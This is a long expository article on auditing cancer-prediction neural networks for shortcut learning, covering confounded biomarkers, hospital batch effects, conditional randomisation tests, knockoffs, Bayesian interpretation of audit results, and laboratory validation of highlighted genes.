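Dawood and colleagues looked for this problem in real data and reported in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* (2026) that tissue-image models learn mixed signals. They compared several leading kinds of network that predict biomarkers, such as gene mutations, from stained slides. Their sample was 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

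They first examined the labels, using heatmaps of every pair of biomarkers, and found strong patterns of co-occurrence and mutual exclusion. In the invented example, the odds of a BRAF mutation are 80 to 80 in tumours with MSI and 42 to 798 in the others, an odds ratio of 19. Exclusion also creates shortcuts, because if tumours with mutation A almost never have mutation B, a network can predict that B is absent by recognising A.

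The researchers then measured performance within subgroups. Networks that predict MSI in colorectal cancer did worse among patients who shared other molecular features linked to MSI. The Pathologist reports similar declines among patients whose tumours had a similar number of mutations or the same grade, which is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks under the microscope.

The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* reports that the team used permutation tests as well as subgroups. One way to run such a test is to shuffle the linked biomarker among patients who have the same label, then recompute the difference in scores between patients with and without it. If the real difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the score depends on the linked biomarker even among patients with the same label.

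In colorectal cancer, the networks used the relationship between BRAF and MSI to predict BRAF mutations. Doctors use MSI to select patients for immunotherapy and BRAF mutations to select them for drugs that block the mutant protein. The researchers warn that a network that confuses the two can be clinically useless even if its overall AUC is high.

The networks also did only modestly better than tumour grade, a much simpler predictor. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that, on some tasks, the networks scored just over 80%, compared with around 75% for grade alone. These scores are probably AUCs, the measure the researchers use when discussing BRAF. If so, chance is 50%, and grade alone achieved about five sixths of the networks' improvement over chance.

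Comparing the two scores doesn't show how much a network would add for a doctor who already knows the grade. If the network and the grade carried separate information, combining them would give an AUC of about 0.86, assuming the scores follow normal distributions, and the network would be worth having. If the network mainly measures grade, the combined AUC would stay near 0.80. The fall in performance among high-grade breast cancers suggests that networks partly measure grade. An auditor can find out how much the network adds by fitting one model to grade alone and another to grade plus the network's score, then comparing them on held-out patients.

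These results don't show whether a better network could isolate the mutation. Some mutations may have few visible effects on tissue beyond those they share with other abnormalities. The researchers call for models that represent causes explicitly, but no training method can isolate a mutation that has no distinct effect visible on the slide.

The University of Warwick says current networks can still be used for research, for screening candidates for drug development, and for clinical triage or decision support alongside other evidence. A shortcut does little harm when a network is used only to decide which patients get a molecular test first, as long as every patient who needs the test eventually gets it. The lead researcher, Fayyaz Minhas, says the networks should not replace molecular testing until evaluation standards are stricter.

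### Mutations in lung tissue

Researchers can also change the tissue to remove the suspected shortcut, instead of dividing the patients. Shahamatdar, Saeed-Vafa and colleagues (2024) did this in *Deceptive learning in histopathology*. They trained networks on 221 slides from patients with lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, to tell tumours with KRAS mutations from those with EGFR mutations. The networks beat chance by using a correlation between the mutations and the tumours' histological subtypes, which pathologists define by the cells' growth pattern.

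The networks then failed on samples prepared by laser capture microdissection, in which a technician cuts selected cells out of the tissue with a laser. This removes much of the surrounding growth pattern, but a network that had learned how each mutation changes individual cells should still have worked. However, dissected tissue also looks unlike an ordinary slide, which alone might make a network fail. The result is more convincing because the researchers had separate evidence that the networks were using the subtypes.

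In the same work, the researchers judged the networks' strategies trustworthy for detecting tumours and for identifying the organ where a tumour began. Both tasks depend on features that pathologists can see. To name the organ, a network needs tissue identity, which is the main signal in Grundy's network for 33 tumour types.

### Hospital and batch signatures

TCGA collected tumours from many hospitals, which prepared their samples in different ways. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* describes work from 2021 in which networks could easily identify the institution that submitted an image. The data covered more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. Neither standardising the colours of the slides nor varying them during training removed the institution's signature from the images.

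A network can use the signature to predict survival, gene expression and driver mutations because these also differed between the hospitals. Doing so can harm particular groups of patients. If most patients of one ancestry came from a few hospitals, a network may predict their outcomes from those hospitals' signatures and be wrong about similar patients treated elsewhere.

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, still calls generalisability the central barrier for these networks. It lists differences in stains, scanners, image compression, section thickness and patient mix among the causes. In one case it cites, mutation classifiers trained on TCGA did worse on patients from another hospital.

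A classifier's performance may also fall at a new hospital because the label is determined differently there, so a fall alone does not prove that the classifier relied on a shortcut. According to the same review, laboratories can determine MSI by staining for repair proteins, measuring the repeated DNA or sequencing, and these methods sometimes disagree. A network trained on labels from one method will then appear to make mistakes at a hospital that uses another.

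TCGA's sample codes record the hospital that supplied each tumour and the laboratory plate used to process it. An auditor can use them to run three checks, on gene data as well as on slides:

- Train a network to predict the hospital or the plate. If it succeeds, the signature is available to any network trained on the same data.
- Keep each hospital's patients together, so that none of the hospitals in the test set contributed to training. The network can then no longer gain by recognising a hospital it has seen before.
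- Compute the AUC using only pairs of patients from the same hospital. A network that only recognises hospitals will score 0.5. Pooling these pairs makes the check possible even when each hospital supplied just a few patients.

Developers can also try to remove the signature during training. In adversarial bias rejection, they train a second network to identify a sample's source from the first network's internal activity, and penalise the first network whenever the second succeeds. The colorectal review cites one team that used this method to suppress differences between projects, patients' tissue spots and glass slides. However, the penalty may also suppress a disease feature that is more common at one hospital.

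### Classifying the corners of images

A third approach is to remove the disease from an image and see whether a network can still classify the image. Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried this on 13 public image collections that developers often use to test cancer classifiers. They cut five 20 × 20 pixel squares from every image, one from each corner and one from the centre. They then trained four standard image networks on the full images and, separately, on the squares from each position.

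The squares are too small for a diagnosis, so the researchers expected the networks to be right about 50% of the time. The accuracies were much higher. The table gives results for seven of the collections.

| Collection | Full images | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST (skin) | 94.4% to 95.0% | 93.4% in every corner |
| ISIC-2017 (skin), VGG16 network | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| ISIC-2019 (skin) | 67.9% to 70.9% | 54.3% to 63.8% |
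| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | up to 88.5% | up to 75.6% |
| NoduleMNIST (lung CT) | 84.8% to 87.1% | up to 85.8% |
| PathMNIST (colorectal slides) | up to 98.7% | 82.0% to 90.1% |
| BreakHis (breast slides) | up to 95% | up to 88% |

Okonoda and colleagues conclude that the networks use information unrelated to cancer. But 50% is the wrong comparison for most of these results, because the classes have very different sizes. All four networks scored 93.42% on each of the four corners in DermaMNIST. They most likely put every square in the larger class, which requires no information from the image. VGG16 similarly scored 80.21% on every square from ISIC-2016, which matches the share of benign images in that collection's official test set (304 of 379).

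The researchers repeated some experiments with classes of equal size, but the test images seem to have stayed unbalanced. In the repeat on colorectal slides, the InceptionV3 network apparently put every square from three of the five positions into one class and was right 81.4% of the time. That class must have made up 81.4% of the test images. The best result on any set of squares in that repeat was 82.9%, only 1.5 points higher. The figures for the balanced ultrasound images are identical to those for a skin collection, with some rows relabelled, so one of the two tables must be wrong.

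Some results do beat the accuracy of always guessing the larger class. Networks reached 88% on squares from the breast slides, where about 69% of the images show cancer, and 90.1% on squares from the colorectal slides. But tissue usually fills the whole image in these collections, so even a small square usually contains some. A square that size can't show the structure of a tumour, but its colour and texture may reflect how densely the cells are packed, which is a biological feature. Okonoda and colleagues themselves suggest that colour and texture explain the colorectal result.

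Another weakness of the breast slides is that their 7,909 images come from only 82 patients, about 96 images each. If the researchers divided the images at random, nearly every patient would have images in both the training and test sets, and a network could diagnose a test image by matching its stain to training images from the same patient.

The design is still useful if the auditor splits the data by patient, reports the AUC instead of accuracy, and takes the squares from bare glass outside the tissue. An AUC clearly above 0.5 would then be good evidence of a shortcut in the data. It would not prove that a network trained on full images uses that shortcut, because the tumour may be a much stronger signal.

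### The conditional randomisation test

Subgroups work well for a confounder with two or three possible values. If the auditor wants to fix grade, age, MSI, hospital and the number of mutations all at once, almost every patient will be in a subgroup alone. The conditional randomisation test, which Candès, Fan, Janson and Lv introduced in *Panning for Gold* (2018), avoids dividing the patients. To test whether a network's score adds anything to the confounders, the auditor does the following:

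1. Measure how much the score improves a prediction of the label that already uses the confounders.
2. Estimate the distribution of the score among patients with given values of the confounders, without using the labels.
3. Draw an artificial score for each patient from that distribution.
4. Measure how much the artificial scores improve the prediction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 $m$ times, count the $b$ runs in which the artificial scores help at least as much as the real ones, and compute $p=(b+1)/(m+1)$.

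Suppose the confounders alone predict BRAF mutations with an AUC of 0.80, and adding the network's score raises the AUC to 0.82. If 30 of 999 sets of artificial scores raise it to 0.82 or more, the p-value is 31/1,000, or 0.031. The artificial scores have the same relationship to the confounders as the real scores, so if the real scores consistently improve prediction more, they must carry information that the confounders lack.

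When MSI is the only confounder, drawing artificial scores amounts to shuffling the real scores among patients with the same MSI status. This is the same idea as shuffling labels within each hospital.

The test makes no assumption about how the label depends on the score or the confounders, but it does assume that the auditor knows the distribution of the score given the confounders. In practice, the auditor has to estimate this distribution. Suppose the score rises steeply with the number of mutations and then levels off, but the auditor models the relationship as a straight line. The artificial scores will be wrong for patients with very few or very many mutations, and the real scores may look informative only because they track the number of mutations better than the artificial ones do.

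An auditor can also test a single gene by drawing artificial expression values for it, given all the other genes. Retraining a network for every draw would take too long, so Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (*The Holdout Randomization Test for Feature Selection in Black Box Models*, 2022) train the model once and replace the feature only in held-out samples. Their applications included predicting how cancer cell lines respond to drugs. Liu, Katsevich, Janson and Ramdas (2022) instead reduced the computation by summarising the other features before the repeated draws, and used their version to look for biomarkers of breast cancer stage.

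### Knockoffs

Testing thousands of genes one at a time also requires a correction for multiple tests. Knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015 and *Panning for Gold* extended to more general models, test all the genes together and control the false discovery rate. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a gene's expression values. Swapping any gene with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of the genes and knockoffs unchanged, so the knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the real genes. The analyst makes the knockoffs without using the labels, so they contain no information about the disease beyond what is in the real genes.

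The analyst trains a model on the real genes and the knockoffs together, then subtracts each knockoff's importance from the importance of its gene to get a difference $W_j$. If a gene adds nothing to what the other genes reveal about the label, the model can't distinguish it from its knockoff, and $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative differences is therefore an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. For a target rate $q$, the analyst finds the smallest threshold $t>0$ for which

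$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

and selects every gene with $W_j\ge t$. If 40 genes have differences of at least 0.3 and three have differences of −0.3 or less, the ratio is 4/40, so the 40 genes pass at a false discovery rate of 10%. Because of the added one, at least ten genes have to pass at this rate or none can.

In *False Discovery Rate Control in Cancer Biomarker Selection Using Knockoffs*, Shen, Fu, He and Jiang (2019) used knockoffs to select seven genes associated with how deeply melanoma patients' tumours had grown into the skin.

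Knockoffs work less well when genes are strongly correlated. If two genes nearly always rise and fall together, their knockoffs have to be nearly identical to the originals, and all four get similar importance. The method may then select neither gene, even if one of them drives the disease. As with the conditional randomisation test, the guarantee depends on a good model of the distribution of gene expression, which is hard to estimate for 15,000 genes from a few hundred patients.

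Knockoffs also can't identify a shortcut if the variable behind it is missing from the data. A gene whose measured expression depends on how a hospital stores tissue will predict the label if the mix of labels differs between hospitals, so the gene can pass the test. To prevent this, the analyst has to include the hospital among the variables the test holds fixed.

### Auditing the data before training

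An auditor can look for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a classifier. *Data AUDIT* (2023) screens medical images by measuring two properties of each recorded attribute, such as the patient's sex or the type of scanner. Utility is the amount of information the attribute gives about the label. Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute high in both is a likely shortcut, because a network can detect it and use it to predict the label.

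Utility can be expressed as mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the label $Y$ from learning the attribute $A$:

$$I(Y;A)=\sum_{y,a}P(y,a)\log_2\frac{P(y,a)}{P(y)P(a)}.$$

In the invented colorectal data, the uncertainty about BRAF is 0.535 bits, and learning whether a tumour has MSI reduces it by 0.135 bits, or about a quarter. Networks can also detect MSI from slides fairly well, so MSI would rank as a serious shortcut risk. A scanner that left an obvious mark but handled the same share of mutated tumours as every other scanner would have high detectability and no utility.

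*Data AUDIT* tests the method by adding artefacts to images and training hundreds of models, and reports that the method reliably identified artefacts that were almost imperceptible. It also applies the method to a popular collection of skin lesion images. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extends the approach to other kinds of medical data under the name G-AUDIT and plots each attribute's detectability against its utility. It argues that comparing patient records between groups is not enough, because this doesn't show whether the images or measurements given to a network contain the recorded information.

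The results of G-AUDIT are hypotheses about risk that the auditor still has to test on the trained network, because a network might ignore an attribute with high detectability and utility if the disease itself is easier to detect. The plot is most useful for choosing which confounders to test, since testing every possible one would produce false alarms.

### Small subgroups, missing confounders and over-adjustment

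Most subgroup tests have too few patients. If a network's true AUC is 0.5, its estimated AUC in a subgroup with $n_1$ mutated and $n_0$ unmutated tumours has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}.$$

With 80 mutated and 80 unmutated tumours, the standard error of the AUC is 0.05. With ten mutated and 20 unmutated, it is 0.11, so any AUC between about 0.28 and 0.72 would be consistent with chance. A network with a useful AUC of 0.70 could easily fail the test in such a subgroup. An auditor should report the interval for each subgroup and not treat a nonsignificant result as proof of a shortcut.

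Errors in recording the confounder can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the laboratory misses MSI in 16 of the 160 tumours that have it, and eight of those 16 have a BRAF mutation. The group recorded as having no MSI now contains 856 tumours, 50 of them mutated. A network that perfectly detects MSI and nothing else will predict a mutation in the 16 misrecorded tumours and be right about eight of them, compared with about one expected by chance. The p-value is below one in a million, so the network appears to have learned something about BRAF beyond MSI, when it has only detected MSI more accurately than the laboratory did. An unrecorded confounder has the same effect on a larger scale, and no calculation on the existing data can rule one out.

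Adjustment can also create a correlation. Suppose that either a mutation or heavy inflammation is enough to make a pathologist rate a tumour as high grade, and that the two are otherwise unrelated. Among high-grade tumours, those without the mutation will usually have the inflammation, because something must have raised their grade. A network that detects only inflammation will appear to predict the absence of the mutation in that subgroup, although inflammation is unrelated to the mutation in patients as a whole.

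Holding a confounder constant may remove the biology that the network was supposed to learn. Many colorectal tumours develop MSI when methylation switches off the repair gene MLH1, and BRAF mutations are closely associated with that methylation. If the mutation helps to cause the methylation, MSI is partly a consequence of the mutation, and comparing only patients with the same MSI status hides part of the mutation's effect. The network could then fail the subgroup test while detecting a real effect of BRAF. Whether to adjust for MSI depends on the claim being tested. A doctor choosing a BRAF drug needs a network that can distinguish BRAF mutations from MSI, so the adjustment is right. A biologist studying how BRAF mutations change a tumour should report the results both with and without it.

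## Combining the results into a verdict

After running all these checks, an auditor has a set of p-values and still has to decide whether the network learned the biology its developers claim. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 99% chance that it did. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret such results, with more than 15,000 participants. Participants often mistook a p-value for the probability of a hypothesis, and misunderstandings were widespread even among those who teach statistics.

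A p-value can't be the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes that it is. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) adds that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, so a small one does not show which assumption is wrong. A small p-value in an overlap test may mean that the network has learned about cancer genes, but it may also occur because the genes are correlated or because the analyst ran 60 tests and reported one.

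### From a test result to a probability

Call a network sound if it relies on the claimed biology. To find the probability that a network is sound, an auditor needs to know how likely this was before the test, how often sound networks pass, and how often other networks pass. Bayes' rule combines the three:

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})+P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not sound})\,P(\text{not sound})}.$$

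Suppose a network is equally likely to be sound or to rely on a shortcut. Suppose also, for illustration, that 90% of sound networks and 60% of shortcut networks show enrichment for cancer genes. If the network shows enrichment, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. A smaller p-value might not help, because a shortcut such as tumour growth rate can produce very strong enrichment.

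If the auditor instead uses a stricter control that only 5% of shortcut networks pass, a pass raises the probability that the network is sound to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. A stricter control would probably fail more sound networks too, but even if only half of them passed, the probability after a pass would still be 91%.

The starting probability also matters. If only one network in ten is sound, 90 sound networks and 45 shortcut networks out of 1,000 would pass the stricter control, so a network that passed would have a 67% chance of being sound. Auditors rarely know the starting probability, but they can report the ratio of the sound networks' pass rate to the shortcut networks' pass rate, which is 1.5 for the enrichment test and 18 for the stricter control. Readers can then multiply their own starting odds by that ratio.

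### Measuring the pass rates

Real pass rates have to come from networks whose basis for classifying is known. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used such networks in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* to test an audit of skin lesion classifiers. The audit uses an image generator with a separate setting for each of seven features that dermatologists look for, such as pigmentation. The researchers turn up one setting at a time and record how much the network's score changes. For the test, they trained some networks to detect a single named feature and others on shuffled melanoma labels.

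The audit identified the right feature in all eight networks trained to detect pigmentation, but the same rule would also have accepted four of the 18 shuffled-label networks as pigmentation detectors. At these rates, passing the audit would raise the probability that a network detects pigmentation from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.22), or 82%. With only 18 shuffled-label networks, the true rate of false passes could be from 6% to 48%, so the probability could be from 68% to 94%.

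A better statistic was the target feature's lead over the next strongest feature, divided by the spread of the network's scores. Seven of the eight pigmentation networks had a higher value than any shuffled-label network. However, the researchers chose this statistic after seeing the results. Their shuffled-label networks also measure only how often the audit gives a false positive by chance. Measuring how often shortcuts cause false positives would require training networks on data with a built-in shortcut.

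It is hard to build a network whose basis for its predictions is known. Rahman and colleagues first trained a network to detect a blue-whitish veil, a haze over some melanomas, using the quarter of images with the highest veil scores and the quarter with the lowest. Almost every image had a score near zero, so the two groups hardly differed in veil, but they differed greatly in visible blood vessels. The audit reported that the network responded to blood vessels and pigmentation. This counted as a failure because the network had been trained to detect veil, but the audit was probably right about the network. The researchers then matched the images on the other six features. They note that even after matching, only the network's training target is known, not its mechanism.

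### When a sound network fails

An overlap test can also miss real enrichment. In the earlier example, the top list has 200 genes from a background of 5,000 that includes 350 cancer genes, so the list would contain 14 cancer genes on average by chance. By the hypergeometric test, 20 cancer genes give a p-value of 0.065 and 21 give 0.039, so the list must contain at least 21 to pass at the 5% level.

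If the network's true enrichment is 1.5-fold, its lists will contain 21 cancer genes on average, and it will pass only about 54% of the time, a share called the test's statistical power. With a two-fold enrichment, the power rises to about 95%. With a list of 400 genes and a 1.5-fold enrichment, the power would be about 83%, but enrichment usually weakens further down a ranking, so a longer list may not help.

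Failing such a test is weak evidence against a network. If a 1.5-fold enrichment and no enrichment are equally likely before the test, failing lowers the probability of enrichment from 50% to about 33%. A list with 17 cancer genes, for example, has 1.2 times the expected number, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.9. Reporting the interval shows that the result is consistent both with no enrichment and with almost twice the expected number.

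Low power also makes comparisons between networks unreliable. At 54% power, two equally good networks will get different verdicts about half the time. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* describes a similar error in studies of gene expression, where researchers select genes that are significant in one comparison but not in another. Such genes were enriched for immune responses even when the researchers had assigned the groups at random. This false result looked relevant because the study concerned an infectious disease.

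The auditor can lose some of the biology when ranking the genes, before the overlap test. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, measured this loss for height rather than cancer. They added 400 artificial genetic variants with known effects to data from about 300,000 people, then trained a network to predict height. Integrated gradients placed all 100 variants with simple additive effects in the top 1% of the ranking. Of the 100 recessive variants, which have an effect only when a person has two copies, it placed one in the top 1%. Averaging the attributions over noisy copies of the input raised this to 24. Part of the loss may come from the network, since no attribution method can find a variant that the network never learned to use.

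Reynolds and Pan also trained a network on real variants mixed with an equal number of decoys, which they made by shuffling people's data. They used the decoys, much like knockoffs, to estimate the false positives among the top-ranked variants. When they ranked variants by saliency, they estimated that 92% of the real variants in the top 1% were associated with height, but only 36% of those in the top 20%. Lengthening a list to gain power therefore also increases the share of false positives.

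A larger sample or a longer list won't help a network pass if it uses biology missing from the reference set. The network that identifies tumours from passenger mutations would fail a test against driver genes, and a network that relies on a still-unknown cancer mechanism would fail a test against known ones. In both cases the auditor can still check whether the list is faithful and stable, and then look for evidence outside the reference set.

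### An invented audit

Suppose a network uses the expression of 5,000 genes to predict whether a breast tumour has a mutation in TP53. Its developers claim that it detects the mutation's effect on DNA repair. The auditor has 400 tumours that were not used in training, 160 of them with the mutation. Before starting, the auditor chooses 200 DNA-repair genes from the network's inputs as the reference set and sets the length of the top list at 200. The numbers in this example are invented.

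1. **Chance:** The network has an AUC of 0.72. None of 999 networks trained on shuffled labels does as well, so p = 0.001.
2. **Random genes:** A network retrained on the top 200 genes alone has an AUC of 0.71. Of 999 random sets of 200 genes, 21 do at least as well, so p = 0.022.
3. **The gene list:** Lists from different training runs share an average of 110 genes, where chance would give eight. Replacing the top 200 genes with their average values lowers the AUC from 0.72 to 0.56. Replacing 200 random genes lowers it to 0.71.
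4. **Overlap:** The top list contains 22 DNA-repair genes, compared with eight expected by chance, so p = 0.00001.
5. **Biases:** Random lists matched for expression, variance and length contain 12 DNA-repair genes on average. Of 999 such lists, 11 contain at least 22, so p = 0.012.
6. **Control networks:** One of 99 untrained networks has at least 22 DNA-repair genes in its top list (p = 0.02), as do two of 99 networks trained on shuffled labels (p = 0.03).
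7. **Shortcuts:** Of the 160 mutated tumours, 120 are high grade, compared with 80 of the 240 others. When the auditor compares only tumours of the same grade, the AUC falls to 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.61.

The last result changes the verdict because a score that only separated high-grade from low-grade tumours would have an AUC of 0.71, almost the same as the network's. High-grade tumours tend to grow fast, and dividing cells switch on many DNA-repair genes, so one would expect this gene list from a network that detects grade.

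The auditor can conclude that the network learned something real about these tumours and that it relies partly on DNA-repair genes. The results don't support the claim that it detects TP53 mutations through their effect on DNA repair. A doctor who already knows the grade would gain little from the network. As with BRAF and MSI, a biologist would want to see both AUCs, because the mutation itself may raise the grade.

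Other patterns of results allow other conclusions:

| Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| The predictions do not beat chance | There is no good reason to interpret the gene list |
| The predictions beat chance, but random genes do as well | The network may be useful, but its top genes are not special |
| The gene list is unstable or unfaithful | The network may be useful, but the list is not evidence about what it uses |
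| The list is faithful but not enriched | The network may use other biology or a shortcut, or the test may have too little power |
| The list is enriched, but control networks match the reference set as well | The match is not evidence of learning |
| The list beats the controls, but accuracy disappears when a confounder is held fixed | The network mainly uses the confounder or something linked to it |
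| The network passes every check in one cohort | The claim is well supported for similar patients, unless there is an unrecorded confounder |
| The list also replicates, and altering its genes has the predicted effect | The genes probably help to cause the effect in the cells tested |

### Why the p-values cannot be multiplied

A network that recognised only grade could have produced all six p-values in the invented audit. They come from the same network and largely the same tumours, so one cause can make them all small. Their product, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, is therefore not overwhelming evidence for the developers' claim.

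Even when the tests are independent, the product of their p-values is not a p-value. Two independent p-values of 0.05 have a product of 0.0025, but a product that small or smaller occurs by chance about 1.7% of the time.

Combining test results with Bayes' rule also requires knowing how the results depend on one another. Suppose an auditor runs five tests, each of which 90% of sound networks and 60% of shortcut networks pass. If the results are independent within each kind of network, passing all five raises the probability that a network is sound from 50% to 88%. If the same networks pass every test, the first pass raises the probability to 60% and the other four add nothing. An auditor would have to measure how often each kind of network passes all the tests to know where a real set falls between these extremes.

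Published studies sometimes count related results as separate evidence. *Machine learning–guided multimodal profiling defines perturbed immune states* offers "three converging lines of evidence" that its network captures plausible biology. They are the overlap with prognostic genes, the enrichment for immune pathways, and the match between important cell-surface markers and known types of immune cell. But all three come from one network's attributions and from the same 77 people's data. If the laboratory had handled the patients' blood differently from the healthy donors', this could have affected all three.

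Rahman and colleagues count their evidence more carefully. In one set of tests, the audit identified the right feature in all 12 networks. The four networks for each feature shared their training images and differed only in architecture or random starting weights, so the researchers count the three features, not the 12 networks, as separate pieces of evidence.

### Fixing the analysis beforehand

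Before the first test, the auditor should decide what counts as a pass and what to do after a failure. In the invented audit, the developers might respond to the grade result by trying subgroups until the network passed in one by chance. They could reasonably claim instead that the network measures grade, but they would have to test this on new tumours, because the current ones suggested the claim.

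Rahman and colleagues wrote each pass rule into their code before running the test it applied to. For one rule, they also printed a digital fingerprint of its text, which would reveal any later change. When the audit failed its first rule because of the veil network, they reported the failure, designed better controls and set a new rule before the next run. They did not register any rules with an outside body, so readers have to trust their account of the order of events.

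### Replication in other patients

Testing a network on a second group of patients makes the checks less dependent on each other, but it would not reveal the shortcut in the invented audit if TP53 mutations were also linked to high grade in that group.

Replication can separate strong findings from weak ones. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, turning up the pigmentation setting raised the melanoma score in all 15 networks trained on one image collection and all six trained on another. Turning up the setting for regression structures (areas where a lesion has faded) raised the score in the first six networks tested on the first collection, but clearly did so in only one of the six trained on the second. All these tests used the same image generator, so an error in the generator could still affect the results for both collections.

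P-NET, the network that distinguishes primary from metastatic prostate cancer, also correctly classified 73% of the primary tumours in one outside cohort and 80% of the metastatic tumours in another (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*). This is good evidence that its predictions do not depend on luck, but it does not show that a network trained on those patients would rank the same genes highly.

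### Altering the highlighted genes

The most direct way to find out whether a gene matters to a tumour is to change it in living cells. Elmarakeby and colleagues did this with MDM4, a gene that P-NET had ranked highly. MDM4 can block p53, the protein made from TP53, which restrains cell growth. They report three results:

- In a screen of 17,255 gene sequences, prostate cancer cells that overproduced MDM4 were more resistant to enzalutamide, a drug for advanced prostate cancer.
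- Disabling MDM4 with the gene-editing tool CRISPR significantly slowed the growth of prostate cancer cells, compared with cells that received a control edit.
- A drug that blocks MDM4 worked better on cells with a normal TP53 gene than on cells with a mutated one, as expected if MDM4 acts by blocking p53.

MDM4 also passed Esser-Skala and Fortelny's comparison with shuffled labels. Together, these results are good evidence that MDM4 matters in some prostate cancers and that P-NET's ranking of it did not come only from the network's structure.

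These experiments are weaker evidence that P-NET's rankings are reliable in general. The researchers chose MDM4 partly because they already knew it was linked to p53, and a biologist might have predicted the results without a network. The CRISPR experiment used LNCaP and three cell lines derived from it, so all four trace back to one patient. The drug also blocks MDM2, a related gene that restrains p53 too. Slower growth in a dish does not show that MDM4 helps a tumour spread, which is closer to what P-NET was trained to predict.

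To test the ranking, a laboratory would have to include low-ranked genes too, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. Suppose technicians who don't know the ranking disable 20 top-ranked genes and 20 low-ranked ones. If growth slows for nine of the top-ranked genes and three of the low-ranked ones, the one-sided p-value is 0.041. Much of this work may already have been done for P-NET. The enzalutamide screen covered most human genes, so an auditor could check whether P-NET's top-ranked genes as a group caused more resistance than the rest.

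*Toward trustworthy virtual cells* describes a similar case. SHAP values from ProteinTalks, a model trained on how the proteins in cells respond to perturbations, suggested that the gene AKR1C3 was involved in drug resistance. An experiment that reduced the gene's activity supported this.

Some laboratory work tests a model's predictions but not its explanations. *A novel explainable AI for revealing determinants of cancer drug response* reports that its model was right about five of six cell lines treated with the drug pictilisib. The paper also takes this as support for the model's gene-level explanations, but the experiment did not test the effect of altering the highlighted genes. The evidence for the predictions is limited too, since guessing by coin toss would get at least five of six right 11% of the time.

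The widely used ACMG/AMP clinical rules for interpreting inherited gene variants also give experiments more weight than predictions. İlgen and colleagues explain that a computational prediction counts only as supporting evidence under these rules, while strong functional evidence requires a validated laboratory assay. Newer assays can test thousands of variants at once, but many genes have no such assay.

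### A reporting checklist

A report on an audit should include:

- the exact claim about the network, and the patients it is meant to apply to;
- the accuracy on held-out patients, with comparisons against shuffled labels and random genes;
- the attribution method, baseline and cut-off, with the results of the stability and faithfulness checks;
- the reference set and its version, the background, the observed and expected overlap with a confidence interval, and the smallest enrichment the test could reliably detect;
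- the number and type of control networks, and the full range of their results;
- each confounder tested, with subgroup sizes and intervals, and any suspected confounder missing from the data;
- every analysis the auditor ran, which rules were fixed beforehand, and which of them failed;
- which checks share patients, networks or reference data;
- any replication or laboratory results, including the genes that had no effect.
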